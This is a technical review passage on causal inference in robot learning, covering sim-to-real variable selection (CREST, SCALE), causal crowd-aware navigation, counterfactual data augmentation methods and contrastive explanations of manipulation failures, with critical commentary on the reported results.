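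To test how the other 65 can affect a policy, Lee and colleagues trained networks on blocks with colours from half of the colour range. They then moved the networks to a more detailed physics simulator, which stood in for a real robot, with blocks in either the same colours or colours from the other half. The table shows how many further training updates each network needed, averaged over ten training runs.

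| Network | Inputs | Updates, familiar colours | Updates, new colours | Runs that needed no updates, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70 | 1.6 | 17.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Reduced | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Partitioned | 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 9 of 10 |

A network with no colour input can't react to colour, so the robustness of the smaller networks follows from their design. The informative results are that CREST selected the right inputs and that the full network needed about eleven times as many updates when given new colours, which are irrelevant to stacking.

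The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm with ten blocks, without further training. In ten attempts each, the full network stacked the block once, the reduced network four times and the partitioned network six times. A hand-written policy that used the known geometry succeeded all ten times with the same camera and controller, so the learned policies must have added errors of their own. The partitioned network missed the target position by 1.4 cm on average and the hand-written policy by 0.9 cm, with blocks 4.2 cm wide. CREST had found the right structure, but the values learned in simulation weren't accurate enough, and this test left out the stage that would have adjusted them. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and four could be chance.

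The second task, opening a crate to a given angle, was harder to transfer because the simplified simulator modelled the crate's geometry but not the forces on it. CREST kept six of 80 variables: the crate's three position coordinates, its orientation, the position of the grip along the hinge, and the desired angle. The next table shows how many updates were needed in the detailed simulator for crates of different stiffness. The last column is for networks trained without the simplified simulator.

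| Network | Light crate | Normal crate | Stiff crate | Normal crate, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.9 | 12.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |
| Reduced | 3.2 | 7.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Partitioned, small | 9.1 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 14.2 |
| Partitioned, large | 9.2 | 14.3 | 19.1 | 15.8 |

The reduced network performed best at every stiffness. The partitioned networks needed more updates than the full network on the light and normal crates, and their earlier training saved almost no updates. Lee and colleagues suggest that the partition may not suit this problem.

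A plausible reason is that the partition relies on the simulator more than the list of relevant variables does. Without forces, the best height for the centre of the arm's circular path depends only on the crate's height. With a stiff hinge, the arm lags behind its commanded path, so the best height may also depend on how far the crate has to open. The reduced network can learn this dependence because it uses all six variables for every setting, whereas the part of the partitioned network that sets the height never receives the desired opening angle.

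### When either of two causes is enough

CREST changes one variable at a time, so it can miss variables that matter only jointly. Lee, Vats and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *SCALE*, where they used CREST in a larger system. A robot had to push a peg 1 cm wide into a hole 1.3 cm wide, with only a rough estimate of the hole's position and no sensor feedback. Pushing straight down at the estimated position worked 34% of the time. Each scene also had four walls around the hole at known positions, and the robot could do better by first pressing the peg against a wall to locate it.

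In 56 of 210 solved scenes, CREST identified no relevant variables. The robot's solution in these scenes relied on two walls. When CREST moved either wall, the other still guided the peg into the hole, so the task succeeded and CREST marked both as irrelevant.

Success here needs only one of the two walls, so when both are in place, no single change makes the robot fail. Lee and colleagues say that their assumption of disentangled variables fails in this case, but the simulator can move each wall separately, so the variables are not entangled. Moving both walls at once would reveal the dependence. However, the 80 variables of the crate task form 3,160 pairs, and three interchangeable causes would require changing three variables at once. CREST had found every relevant variable in an artificial test problem, but each of those variables shifted the result by itself, so the test couldn't reveal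 this weakness.

Whether a variable matters can also depend on the scene. Suppose another block stands between the held block and the destination block. If this obstacle is shorter than the destination block, the robot can ignore the obstacle's height. If it is taller, the robot has to lift the held block over the obstacle and then lower it, so the heights of both the obstacle and the destination block matter. A single list of relevant variables doesn't show this difference, much as a fixed causal graph doesn't show whether a gripper is touching a block.

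SCALE uses the difference to train separate skills. It runs CREST on many solved scenes, groups those with the same relevant variables, and trains a policy, or skill, for each large group. It also trains a classifier for each skill to predict where that skill will succeed. The robot uses the skill with the highest predicted chance of success.

In the obstacle task, two linear skills solved all 320 test scenes, while a single linear policy solved 62% to 64%. In the peg task, SCALE's linear skills solved 96% of scenes, while a single linear policy given all the wall positions solved 63%. The mistaken skill with no inputs did little harm, because its predicted success was lower than the other skills' and the robot never chose it.

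Having multiple skills helped much less in ordinary block stacking with five blocks and 36 variables. SCALE solved 90.5% of simulated scenes, compared with 89.9% for a single policy that used the five inputs CREST selected most often. On a real arm, each stacked the block in nine of ten attempts, while a policy with all 36 inputs succeeded in five. This supports dropping irrelevant inputs, but it is little evidence about whether having several skills helps, because SCALE used the same skill in every real attempt.

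SCALE's results also suggest that the relevant variables can depend on the simulator. CREST found the held block's rotation irrelevant in its simplified simulator. In the more detailed physics simulator that SCALE used, rotation mattered in 15 of 585 scenes, apparently because the block wasn't fully stable when it landed. Part of the difference may come from the definition of success, since SCALE's reward penalised blocks that moved after release.

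The CMU Robotics Institute's announcement of the defence of Lee's thesis, *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2024), groups CREST and SCALE as "structural sim-to-real transfer". *What Went Wrong?* (2023) applies causal discovery to the simulator instead. Its method, COMPASS, learns a causal graph of which simulator parameters affect the difference between simulated and real movements, and uses it to narrow the search for better parameter values.

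### Planning a route through a crowd

CREST carries over a list of inputs. The navigation framework that Castri and colleagues published in 2026 carries over a whole causal graph, for a wheeled robot that has to find its way through a venue full of people. The researchers simulated a poster session and a buffet for one hour each and ran J-PCMCI+ on the combined recordings. The resulting graph has these arrows:

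- Time and place influence crowd density.
- Crowd density and unexpected obstacles influence the robot's speed.
- Speed and obstacles influence how fast the battery drains.

The graph matched the researchers' expectations, but they had also written the simulator. *Causality-enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2025) describes its rules. Simulated people choose destinations with probabilities that depend on the time of day, and a formula calculates battery drain from speed and triples that drain when there is an unexpected obstacle. Causal discovery recovered these rules from the recordings, which is a useful check on the discovery method but not evidence that the same rules hold in a real building.

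Castri and colleagues kept the arrows of the causal graph learned in simulation but recalculated its probabilities from real data. Twenty volunteers acted out the two scenes, forming queues in a corridor for the poster session and moving between mock food stations for the buffet. A laser scanner on the robot tracked them for two minutes in each scene. To update the probabilities, the system counts how often each value of a variable occurred for each combination of values of its direct causes. The researchers estimate that learning the graph from real data as well would have taken about two hours of recording.

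Two minutes of observation can be enough to measure how crowded each part of a staged scene is, but not how crowding changes over a day. The robot was then tested in the same two scenes. In a stronger test of transfer, done in simulation, the robot took the graph from the conference to an airport and updated the probabilities from two minutes of observation there. In 200 trials per scenario, it completed more tasks than both a shortest-path planner and a planner designed to keep its distance from people.

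The robot plans on a map of waypoints. The cost of moving from waypoint u to waypoint v is:

c(u, v) = 1 · distance(u, v) + 10 · D̂(v) + 5 · L̂(u, v)

D̂(v) is the expected number of people per square metre at v at the current time, and L̂(u, v) is the expected battery drain from u to v. A standard search algorithm, A\*, finds the route with the lowest total. In an invented example, a direct route of 21 metres passes two waypoints with 0.8 people per square metre each, and a detour of 35 metres is empty. Ignoring battery drain, the total is 21 + 8 + 8 = 37 for the direct route and 35 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

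On the physical robot, the researchers compared this planner with one that always takes the shortest path:

| Scene | Planner | Planned route | Waypoints completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster session | Shortest path | 21.5 m | 3 of 9 |
| Poster session | Causal | 36.8 m | 10 of 10 |
| Buffet | Shortest path | 19.2 m | 2 of 6 |
| Buffet | Causal | 30.6 m | 9 of 9 |

The shortest-path planner drove the robot into the crowd in both scenes and aborted the run. The causal planner completed 100% of its waypoints, compared with about 33% for the shortest-path planner, and generally kept the robot more than 3.6 metres from the centres of the groups. Each planning query took about 0.12 seconds on the robot's computer.

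These are percentages of waypoints along a route, so once the robot gets stuck, every later waypoint counts as a failure. They are weak evidence of how often either planner would succeed in repeated runs, and Castri and colleagues leave a multi-trial evaluation to future work.

### What causal adjustment adds

The shortest-path planner had no information about crowds, so its failure shows that a robot does better if it knows where people are standing, whether or not that knowledge comes from a causal model. The planner designed to keep its distance from people would have been a fairer comparison, but it appears only in the simulated results.

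The crowd forecast is written as an intervention, E[D | do(T = t), W = v], where D is the crowd density, T the time and W the waypoint. Intervening on a variable differs from conditioning on it only if the graph has an arrow into that variable. Nothing in the graph influences the time of day, so setting the time to noon gives the same forecast as looking up the crowd density observed at noon. Castri and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper. The robot would take the same route if it used a table of average crowd density by time and place, built without a causal graph.

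The battery forecast needs adjustment, but it has little effect on the route. The planner assumes a constant speed and the same chance of obstacles everywhere, so the expected drain is proportional to distance. The battery term therefore just increases the weight on distance, by roughly a tenth with the drain rates in the 2025 simulator.

The 2025 paper separates the two forecasts in a test where a robot attempted 2,090 tasks in a simulated warehouse with 50 workers, using four versions of the planner. The two additions tested were routing with the crowd and battery forecasts, and refusing any task predicted to leave the battery with too little charge.

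| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 55.9% |
| Shortest path, with refusal | 57.5% |
| Forecast-based routing | 87.7% |
| Forecast-based routing, with refusal | 89.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from routing, and most of that came from avoiding crowds. Refusal, which depends on the battery forecast, added one to two percentage points. None of the versions combined the crowd forecast with an unadjusted battery forecast, so this gain can't be credited to causal adjustment.

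One experiment in the 2026 paper does isolate the adjustment. Castri and colleagues predicted the battery drain at the robot's maximum speed in two ways, from the same model and the same data:

P(L | S) = Σ_o P(L | S, O = o) P(O = o | S)

P(L | do(S)) = Σ_o P(L | S, O = o) P(O = o)

Here L is the battery drain, S the speed and O whether there is an unexpected obstacle. The second line is the adjustment formula from the bin example, with obstacles in place of weight. Obstacles slow the robot, so most moments at full speed have no obstacles. Obstacles also drain the battery, so the first prediction, which averages over those moments, comes out too low.

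As an invented example, suppose an obstacle is present 25% of the time, and the robot moves at full speed 90% of the time when the way is clear and 30% of the time when it isn't. An obstacle is then present for only 10% of the time spent at full speed. If the drain is 1 unit without an obstacle and 3 with one, the first formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 units. The second gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, so the unadjusted forecast is 20% lower.

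The researchers varied the probability of an obstacle from 10% to 50% and simulated 50 trips at each of five levels. The adjusted prediction had a lower average error at every level. This is good evidence that the adjustment works when the graph is right, as it was by design in the simulator. The real runs were too short to drain the battery measurably, so nobody has yet tested the adjusted prediction on the physical robot.

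The intervention also doesn't quite match what the planner controls. S is the speed the robot actually reaches, but the planner can only set a target, and a robot with a target of 0.5 metres per second still slows down for a suitcase. The mismatch matters little in this simulator, because driving at full speed uses only about a quarter more power than standing still, while an obstacle triples the total. Logging the target speed would be simpler. The planner sets the target before the robot meets an obstacle, so obstacles can't influence it, and the average drain for each target would need no adjustment.

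### Keeping the numbers as well

In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) transferred a causal model from simulation to a real robot without changing its graph or its probabilities. The model predicts whether a person would consider the robot's movement competent, based on the robot's initial orientation, its progress towards the goal, the change in its heading error and how much it turns. Researchers had drawn the graph by hand and estimated the probabilities from people's ratings of a simulated robot.

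The robot normally follows its standard navigation software. The system extrapolates the current velocity over the next eight seconds and uses the model to estimate the probability that the resulting movement would look competent. If the probability is below 0.5, the system searches for the smallest velocity change that would raise it above 0.5 and applies the new velocity for one second.

Liang and colleagues compared this with the standard software alone on three kinds of trip, ten of each, with the same start and goal positions. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so 1 is best. Excess turning is rotation beyond what the robot needed to face the goal, divided by the distance travelled.

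| Trip | System | Time stopped | Path efficiency | Excess turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Standard | 1.2% | 0.981 | 0.000 |
| Straight | With causal model | 5.7% | 0.979 | 0.021 |
| Corner | Standard | 47.4% | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Corner | With causal model | 10.7% | 0.876 | 0.142 |
| Obstacles | Standard | 11.8% | 0.869 | 1.414 |
| Obstacles | With causal model | 7.7% | 0.966 | 0.054 |

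The model improved all three measures when there were obstacles but made straight trips slightly worse. At corners, the robot stopped much less but took a less direct path and turned more than it needed to, although the paper's text lists turning among the improvements. Predicted competence also rose at corners and around obstacles, but this is weak evidence because the system chooses velocities to raise that prediction.

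As in the crowd experiments, the standard software lacked the information in the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a non-causal predictor of competence would have done as well. The model also sometimes steered the robot close to or towards a wall. It has no variable for walls, so new probabilities from the real corridor wouldn't have prevented this. Liang and colleagues propose using the model only when the robot's map shows enough free space around the robot, and adding obstacles to the graph in later versions.

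## Predicting outcomes that were never observed

When a robot tries one action, it doesn't see what another would have done at that moment. Trying the other action next doesn't show this either, because the objects have moved and the disturbances are different. Counterfactual inference estimates the missing outcome from the recorded one. Researchers use it to make extra training data and to compare actions.

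### Infer, replace, predict

In an invented example, a robot shoves a red block towards a blue block 20 cm away. The blocks have equal mass, and the collision passes all of the red block's motion to the blue one. Friction stops them after a combined distance of c × v² metres, where v is the speed of the shove in metres per second and c is larger on slippery tables. The robot doesn't know c for this table, but the average over the tables it has worked on is 0.20. It shoves the red block at 1 metre per second, and the blue block moves 5 cm. Three steps give the distance the blue block would have moved after a shove at 1.2 metres per second:

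1. Infer the hidden situation (abduction). The blocks slid 25 cm in total, so c is 0.25 on this table.
2. Replace the action. Set v to 1.2 and keep c at 0.25.
3. Predict again. The combined distance is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36 metres, so the blue block would have moved 16 cm.

A prediction that ignored the recorded attempt would use the average c of 0.20 and give about 9 cm. Replacing the action can also change the causal graph. After a shove at 0.8 metres per second, the red block would have stopped 4 cm short, so the graph would have had no arrow from red to blue.

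Abduction rarely gives a single answer. If the blue block's mass were also unknown, a small movement could be caused by a rough table or a heavy block. The robot would then keep a probability for each explanation and average its predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

### Recombining recorded trajectories

Some counterfactuals don't require a model of the physics. If the blue block had been at the far end of the table, the shove would not have reached it, and a recording of an undisturbed blue block shows what it would have done. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) built a method called CoDA on this idea in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*.

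Suppose 50 demonstrations each show two objects that never interact. Pairing any trajectory of one object with any trajectory of the other gives up to 50² = 2,500 combinations, including the 50 originals. In general, n recordings of m independent parts give up to nᵐ combinations. Neither object moves in any new way, but the recombined data reduce accidental correlations, such as a bowl always standing beside the cup.

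An undetected contact corrupts many combinations. If the red block pushed the blue one in a single demonstration, 98 of the 2,450 new combinations contain only half of that collision. In some of them the blue block starts to move although nothing touches it, and in others the red block slows down without hitting anything. With five such demonstrations, 470 combinations (19%) are affected. A robot that trains on these data may learn that blocks move by themselves. Recombination can also put two objects in the same place.

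CoDA works on single time steps and uses the local causal graph, which contains only the arrows active at that moment:

1. Take two recorded steps and find the local graph of each.
2. Divide each graph into groups of variables with no arrows between groups.
3. Choose a group that is separate in both steps, and copy its values before and after the step from one recording into the other.
4. Find the local graph of the new step, and discard the step if the group is no longer separate.

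The last check can catch overlapping objects. Each group must also follow the same dynamics in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor never varies within a room, so it appears unrelated to how things move there, but swapping floors between the rooms would produce data showing normal walking on ice.

CoDA was tested on a version of Pong with three parts: two paddles and a ball. The player was trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of recorded steps. The table shows success rates averaged over ten training runs. In the last column, the training data had three recombined steps for each recorded one.

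| Recorded steps | Recorded data only | With steps from a learned world model | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

With CoDA, training on 50,000 recorded steps worked about as well as training on 100,000 without it. CoDA also roughly halved the experience that a simulated robot arm needed to learn to push a block or slide two pucks. In the arm tasks, however, Pitis and colleagues supplied the local graph using a hand-written rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't interact.

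CoDA can't separate two objects that share a cause, such as two boxes that the same gripper is touching. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by predicting the next state instead of copying it. It generates new state-action pairs in which the direct causes of each variable still have a familiar combination of values. A dynamics model then predicts each variable's next value from its direct causes alone.

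Pitis and colleagues argue that a policy often won't generalise by itself, even if the dynamics split into independent parts, because the best action depends on the distant future. A good pool shot, for example, depends on the positions of balls that won't collide until later. The policy therefore has to see many arrangements in training.

In the hardest test, a simulated robot used a hook to sweep two boxes to one side of a table. In the recorded data, it had only ever swept one box and left the other in the middle. The next table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with a column for each of two algorithms for reinforcement learning from fixed data.

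| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| Rebalanced, but the model uses all inputs | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The bottom row is good evidence that the causal structure mattered, since it shows the result of the same rebalancing with an unrestricted model. But the causal model was given the correct local graph, and the rebalancing relied on knowing the test task. The rebalancing spread the boxes' positions evenly, so the data included more cases of both boxes at the side. Two other learning algorithms failed with every dataset.

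### Swapping only what the robot doesn't affect

A robot usually has to learn the local graph, and mistakes in it can make recombination harmful. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem by assuming that objects don't affect one another. Their method, CAIAC, only has to determine which objects the robot's action affects. For object j in state s, it measures

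Cʲ(s) = E_a[ KL( P(s′ʲ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ʲ | s) ) ]

Here s′ʲ is the object's next state, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula measures how much knowing the action changes the prediction of the object's next state, averaged over possible actions. If the result is below a threshold, CAIAC replaces the object's recorded movement with one from another recording in which the robot didn't affect that object either.

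The main test used recordings of an arm performing tasks in a simulated kitchen in a few fixed orders, so that, for example, the light was on only when the microwave was open. During testing, each object not involved in the task had a 50% chance of starting in a random state. The arm moved the kettle successfully in 81% of attempts with CAIAC, 18% with CoDA and 7% with the recorded data alone. It opened the microwave in 75%, 7% and 1% of attempts, respectively.

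On the other four tasks, CAIAC succeeded in 14% of attempts or fewer. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the recordings contained no arm movements that accomplish these tasks from the starting pose. Recombination can't add movements that nobody demonstrated, because it only rearranges the kitchen around the arm.

CoDA did badly here because it had to infer the graph from a transformer's attention weights, which did not correctly show what the arm affected. In a task with two cubes to push, the robot performed worse with CoDA's recombined data than with no extra data. The 10 cm rule had worked well in the same environment, so the problem was probably the inferred graph rather than recombination itself. CAIAC helped in this task when only a fifth of the data was available, but made little difference with the full dataset.

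CAIAC's assumption fails in the two-block example. Once the red block has left the gripper, the robot's next action affects neither block, so CAIAC would treat both as free to swap. It could then replace the blue block's movement just as the red one hits it. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small share of impossible steps and don't check for them. That is reasonable in a kitchen where the microwave can't bump into the kettle, but not when a robot is sorting a pile of objects.

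### Extra demonstrations for camera-based policies

*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) brought recombination to behaviour cloning from images. It splits each demonstration into phases whenever the gripper opens or closes. Within each phase, it replaces the objects that don't affect the action with their counterparts from the same phase of another demonstration, and a simulator renders the new images. It also uses an older technique that moves the relevant object and shifts the arm's path to match.

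The table shows the contribution of each part to the success rate on three simulated tasks.

| Training data | Stack three blocks | Assemble three pieces | Load a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects | 58.7% | 11.3% | 45.0% |
| Moved and recombined objects | 69.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% |
| Both, plus altered images | 71.3% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

Recombination raised success by about 11 percentage points in block stacking, but only about two in the other tasks. In a two-arm task with a single camera, recombination and random image cropping both reached 71%, although cropping uses no causal information. In another test, based on ten demonstrations of putting a sauce bottle in a basket, plain CoDA lowered success from 76.3% to 10.7%. MimicGen, an existing method that moves objects without recombining them, reached 99.0%, and RoCoDA reached 100%.

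A more recent method, SIDO, creates counterfactual demonstrations without recombining anything. Presented in *Static In, Dynamic Out* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it aims to teach a robot to grasp moving objects from demonstrations with only stationary ones. SIDO takes a short segment of a demonstration and bends the arm's path as if the object had moved by a displacement δ by the end of the segment. The k-th target position on the path shifts by ρₖδ, where ρₖ rises from 0 to 1, so the hand ends up in the same position relative to the object as in the original. When the robot is in use, a separate module predicts where the object is going.

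With SIDO, average success across three simulated tasks and four patterns of motion rose from 21% to 50%, and success with stationary objects stayed at 60%. The policy that scored 21% received only the object's current position, whereas SIDO's policy also received the prediction, so part of the gain may come from the prediction rather than the altered demonstrations. SIDO also assumes that a person would approach a moving object exactly as they approach a stationary one. This is plausible at the 2 cm per second used in these tests, but less so for a fast conveyor belt.

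### Comparing actions

Reinforcement learning with a world model usually trains the policy in made-up situations, such as tables with different values of c. If the made-up tables are more slippery than real ones, the policy learns to push too gently. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) starts from recorded episodes instead. Its algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the situation each episode took place in, computes how well the current policy would have done there, and uses the results to improve the policy.

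With a perfect model, both approaches give the same answer on average. The counterfactual approach should do better when the model is right about how things move but wrong about which situations are common. Buesing and colleagues tested it on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player pushes three boxes onto targets and each tile has a 90% chance of appearing empty at any moment. Their algorithm was better than ordinary model-based methods at both evaluating and learning policies. The game suits the method because its movement rules are simple and its hidden layouts are hard to model. A robot's model of contact may be much less accurate, and the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the model matches the world.

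A robot can also use physical simulation to compare actions before trying any of them. *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, now called COBRA-PPM, that does this for stacking blocks. The robot's cameras and grip are imprecise, so for each position where it could put the next block, the system samples possible errors in both, simulates the resulting towers and counts how many stay up. The robot then aims for the centre of the region where the tower is most likely to stand.

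COBRA-PPM, by Cannizzaro and colleagues, can choose where to put the next block in a tower by treating each placement as an intervention, do(A = a). In a detailed simulation with 7.5 cm cubes, it correctly predicted whether a tower would stand in 88.6% of 1,000 cases, and the robot completed 94.2% of its stacking tasks. The paper leaves counterfactuals to future work, so COBRA-PPM doesn't work out whether another position would have kept a fallen tower standing.

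CAG-WAM, the world model that scores an action by its gain over doing nothing, also compares interventions. In training, Guo and colleagues generate eight candidate actions at a time and reward each by its gain. If all eight are worse than doing nothing, training discourages all of them, whereas ranking them against each other would favour the least bad. In use, an action with a gain below 0.05 triggers a second proposal, and the robot carries out an action 30% of the way from the first proposal to the second.

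CAG-WAM succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on the 24 simulated household tasks of the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the next-best system. On the LIBERO benchmark, it scored 99.8%, compared with 98.5%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much each part contributed. Subtracting the score for doing nothing may not help training much, because that score is the same for every candidate in a given situation. In a basic policy-gradient update, subtracting such a constant changes how noisy learning is but not its average direction. The second proposal might account for more of the improvement.

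Yang and colleagues designed WhatIf to compare actions under the same inferred conditions. After an attempt, it infers the objects' mass and friction and any passing disturbance, then predicts the result of every candidate action with those values held fixed. To predict the outcome of an alternative action, it adds the predicted difference between the results of that action and the one taken to the recorded outcome. Errors that affect both predictions equally therefore cancel, and an object that neither action reaches keeps its recorded outcome.

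Using the same situations for every action also saves computation. If the results of two plans have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across situations, comparing them in shared situations takes a tenth as many simulated runs as comparing them in separate ones. The planner does not switch plans if the new one would do worse in too many of the sampled situations. After a failure, it searches for an action that would have succeeded and uses that action as the starting point for planning the next attempt.

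WhatIf reports no results, so it has yet to show that its approach works. Yang and colleagues describe how they would test it by copying the state of a simulator, running a different action with the same random numbers, and comparing the result with the prediction.

### When recorded actions reveal average effects

A robot that learns from an operator's logs can observe how often each outcome followed each action. Yang and colleagues prove when this equals the effect of choosing the action deliberately:

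P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | h, do(a))

Here h is the recorded history up to the action a, and s′ is the next state. The conditions extend those of the bin example to a whole history. The history must contain everything the operator used to choose the action, apart from chance. The operator must sometimes have taken each action in each kind of situation. Setting the action from outside must not directly change anything else.

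A hidden property, such as a block's weight, makes predictions less certain, but it confounds them only if it also influences the choice of action in a way the history doesn't capture. If the operator can't sense the weight either, the weight can vary from block to block without biasing the comparison.

The other requirement is not met if the operator always shoves at 1 metre per second when the blue block is 20 cm away. The log then contains no evidence about a shove at 1.2 metres per second at that distance, so a model has to extrapolate to predict its effect.

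### Why the same data fit different individual effects

Even a perfect log or a randomised trial of unlimited size cannot determine individual effects. Yang and colleagues prove this with two models of the same pair of actions. Let U be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Outcome of action A | Outcome of action B | Effect of switching from A to B |
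|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | U | U | 0 |
| Model 2 | U | −U | −2U |

The bell curve is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U. Both models therefore predict the same distribution of outcomes for A and the same distribution for B, and each attempt reveals the outcome of only one of them. Switching never makes a difference in Model 1 but almost always does in Model 2, where it helps as often as it hurts. The dropped object in the bin example posed the same problem.

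If higher outcomes are better, the probability that switching lowers the outcome by more than 1 is zero in Model 1, 31% in Model 2, and 24% if the two outcomes are independent. All three answers fit the data, so a planner that limits the risk of harm from a switch, as WhatIf's does, depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the logs. Deciding whether a particular failure was avoidable, or explaining it by what would have happened under another action, also depends on such an assumption.

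Starting from the recorded outcome can make a prediction worse. The average effect of switching is zero in both models, so adding it to the outcome of A predicts that B would have given the same result. This is correct in Model 1, but in Model 2 it gives a mean squared error of 4, whereas ignoring the recorded outcome and always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

Both models give the same average effects, so a robot can still rank actions by their expected results, as COBRA-PPM does when it chooses a position for a block. Recombined data can also still be used to train a policy if the local graph is right, because the policy needs examples in which outcomes occur with the right probabilities. Each example doesn't have to match what would really have happened on that occasion.

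In counterfactually guided policy search, averaging over many episodes gives the right value for a policy under either model if the model's distribution of situations is correct. But the method's main attraction is that it can correct a wrong distribution, and that correction depends on the choice of model. For example, if U really averages 0.5 and the log contains only action A, the method would predict an average outcome of 0.5 for B with Model 1 and −0.5 with Model 2.

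Yang and colleagues try to narrow the choice of model with a consistency check during training. WhatIf predicts the outcome of an alternative action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. However, both models in the proof pass this check. In Model 2, an outcome of U under A gives a prediction of −U under B, which in turn gives U under A.

Tests of these predictions give more useful evidence when the hidden properties last. If the hidden variable U reflects a block's mass or a table's friction, the robot can try both actions on the same block and table and compare the results with the predictions. A passing disturbance, such as a cable briefly snagging the arm, doesn't recur in the same form, so what another action would have done at that moment can only be assumed. A simulator can repeat the disturbance exactly, but the result depends on how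 its programmers modelled the interaction between the disturbance and each action.

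## Explaining why a robot's action failed

Suppose a robot drops one cube onto another slightly off-centre, and the upper cube falls onto the table. The offset explains the failure only if a better-centred cube would probably have stayed up. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, proposed a method that makes this comparison. It learns from simulations how the robot's settings affect the outcome, then starts from the failed setting and looks for the closest one that would probably have worked. The difference between the two settings is a contrastive explanation of the failure.

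### Learning a model of stacking

The experimenter first chooses the variables. For stacking cubes 5 cm wide, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro chose six: the upper cube's horizontal offset from the lower one in two directions, the height of the drop, the colours of the two cubes, and whether the upper cube ended up on top. They then simulated 20,000 drops with random settings, which ruled out confounders. Each offset was between −3 and 3 cm, the height was between 0.4 and 10 cm, and each cube had one of four colours.

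They used these data to learn a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The Grow-Shrink algorithm found the graph using independence tests. The graph had arrows to success from both offsets and the drop height, but not from the colours.

Many such algorithms can't handle a yes-or-no outcome with continuous causes, so the researchers divided each offset into five intervals and the drop height into seven. This gave 175 combinations, with about 114 simulated drops each. The predicted chance of success for a combination is the share of its drops in which the cube stayed on top.

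### Searching for the nearest success

After a failure, a breadth-first search works outward from the failed setting:

1. Find the interval that each variable was in, and put this combination of intervals in a queue.
2. Take the first combination out of the queue and list the new combinations that are one interval change away.
3. Look up the predicted success of each new combination. If one exceeds the threshold, stop and return it.
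4. Otherwise, add the new combinations to the end of the queue and go back to step 2.

The search reaches closer combinations first, so it returns one with as few changes as possible. (The published pseudocode puts the failed setting back in the queue at step 4, instead of the new combinations. This must be a misprint, because the search would then never look more than one change away.)

In the paper's second stacking example, the cube started 1.5 cm off-centre in one direction and 5 cm above the lower cube. The threshold was 0.8.

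| Setting | Offset | Drop height | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.6 to 1.8 cm | 4.5 to 5.9 cm | 0.58 |
| Lower drop | 0.6 to 1.8 cm | 3.2 to 4.5 cm | 0.91 |
| Smaller offset | −0.6 to 0.6 cm | 4.5 to 5.9 cm | Above 0.8 |

The search returned the lower drop, so the robot's explanation was that the cube had started too high. Reducing the offset would also have worked, and it too is only one change away. The robot gave the first explanation only because of the order in which the search tries the variables, and that explanation doesn't help someone whose gripper can't go any lower. Returning every solution at the shortest distance would avoid the problem.

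The same thing happened in an example from the second task, dropping a ball into a container. The ball was 5.9 cm off-centre along both horizontal axes, but the explanation was only that it was too far to the right. The container was round, so correcting the other offset should have helped just as much.

The success rate of 0.91 includes attempts that would have succeeded at the original setting, so, as with the dropped object in the bin example, it isn't the chance of saving this attempt. Of 100 attempts at the original setting, 42 would fail. At the lower height only 9 would, so at least 33 of the 42 failures would have become successes. This puts the probability that a lower drop would have prevented this failure between 79% and 100%, which is high enough for the explanation to be useful if the simulator is accurate.

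### Agreement with real robots

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the predictions with 180 real stacking attempts on each of two robots, five at each of 36 settings. They report a "sim2real accuracy" of 71% for the TIAGo robot and 69% for the UR3. For the ball task, they simulated 800,000 drops, compared the predictions with real drops into three containers, and found 72% agreement. They did not retrain either model on real data.

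The paper defines these scores as a normalised difference between predicted and real success probabilities, not as the percentage of correct explanations. If that means one minus the average gap, a score of 70% corresponds to an average gap of 0.30, and a model that predicted 0.5 everywhere would score at least 50%. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because five attempts give only a rough estimate of the real success rate. Where that rate is one half, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.19.

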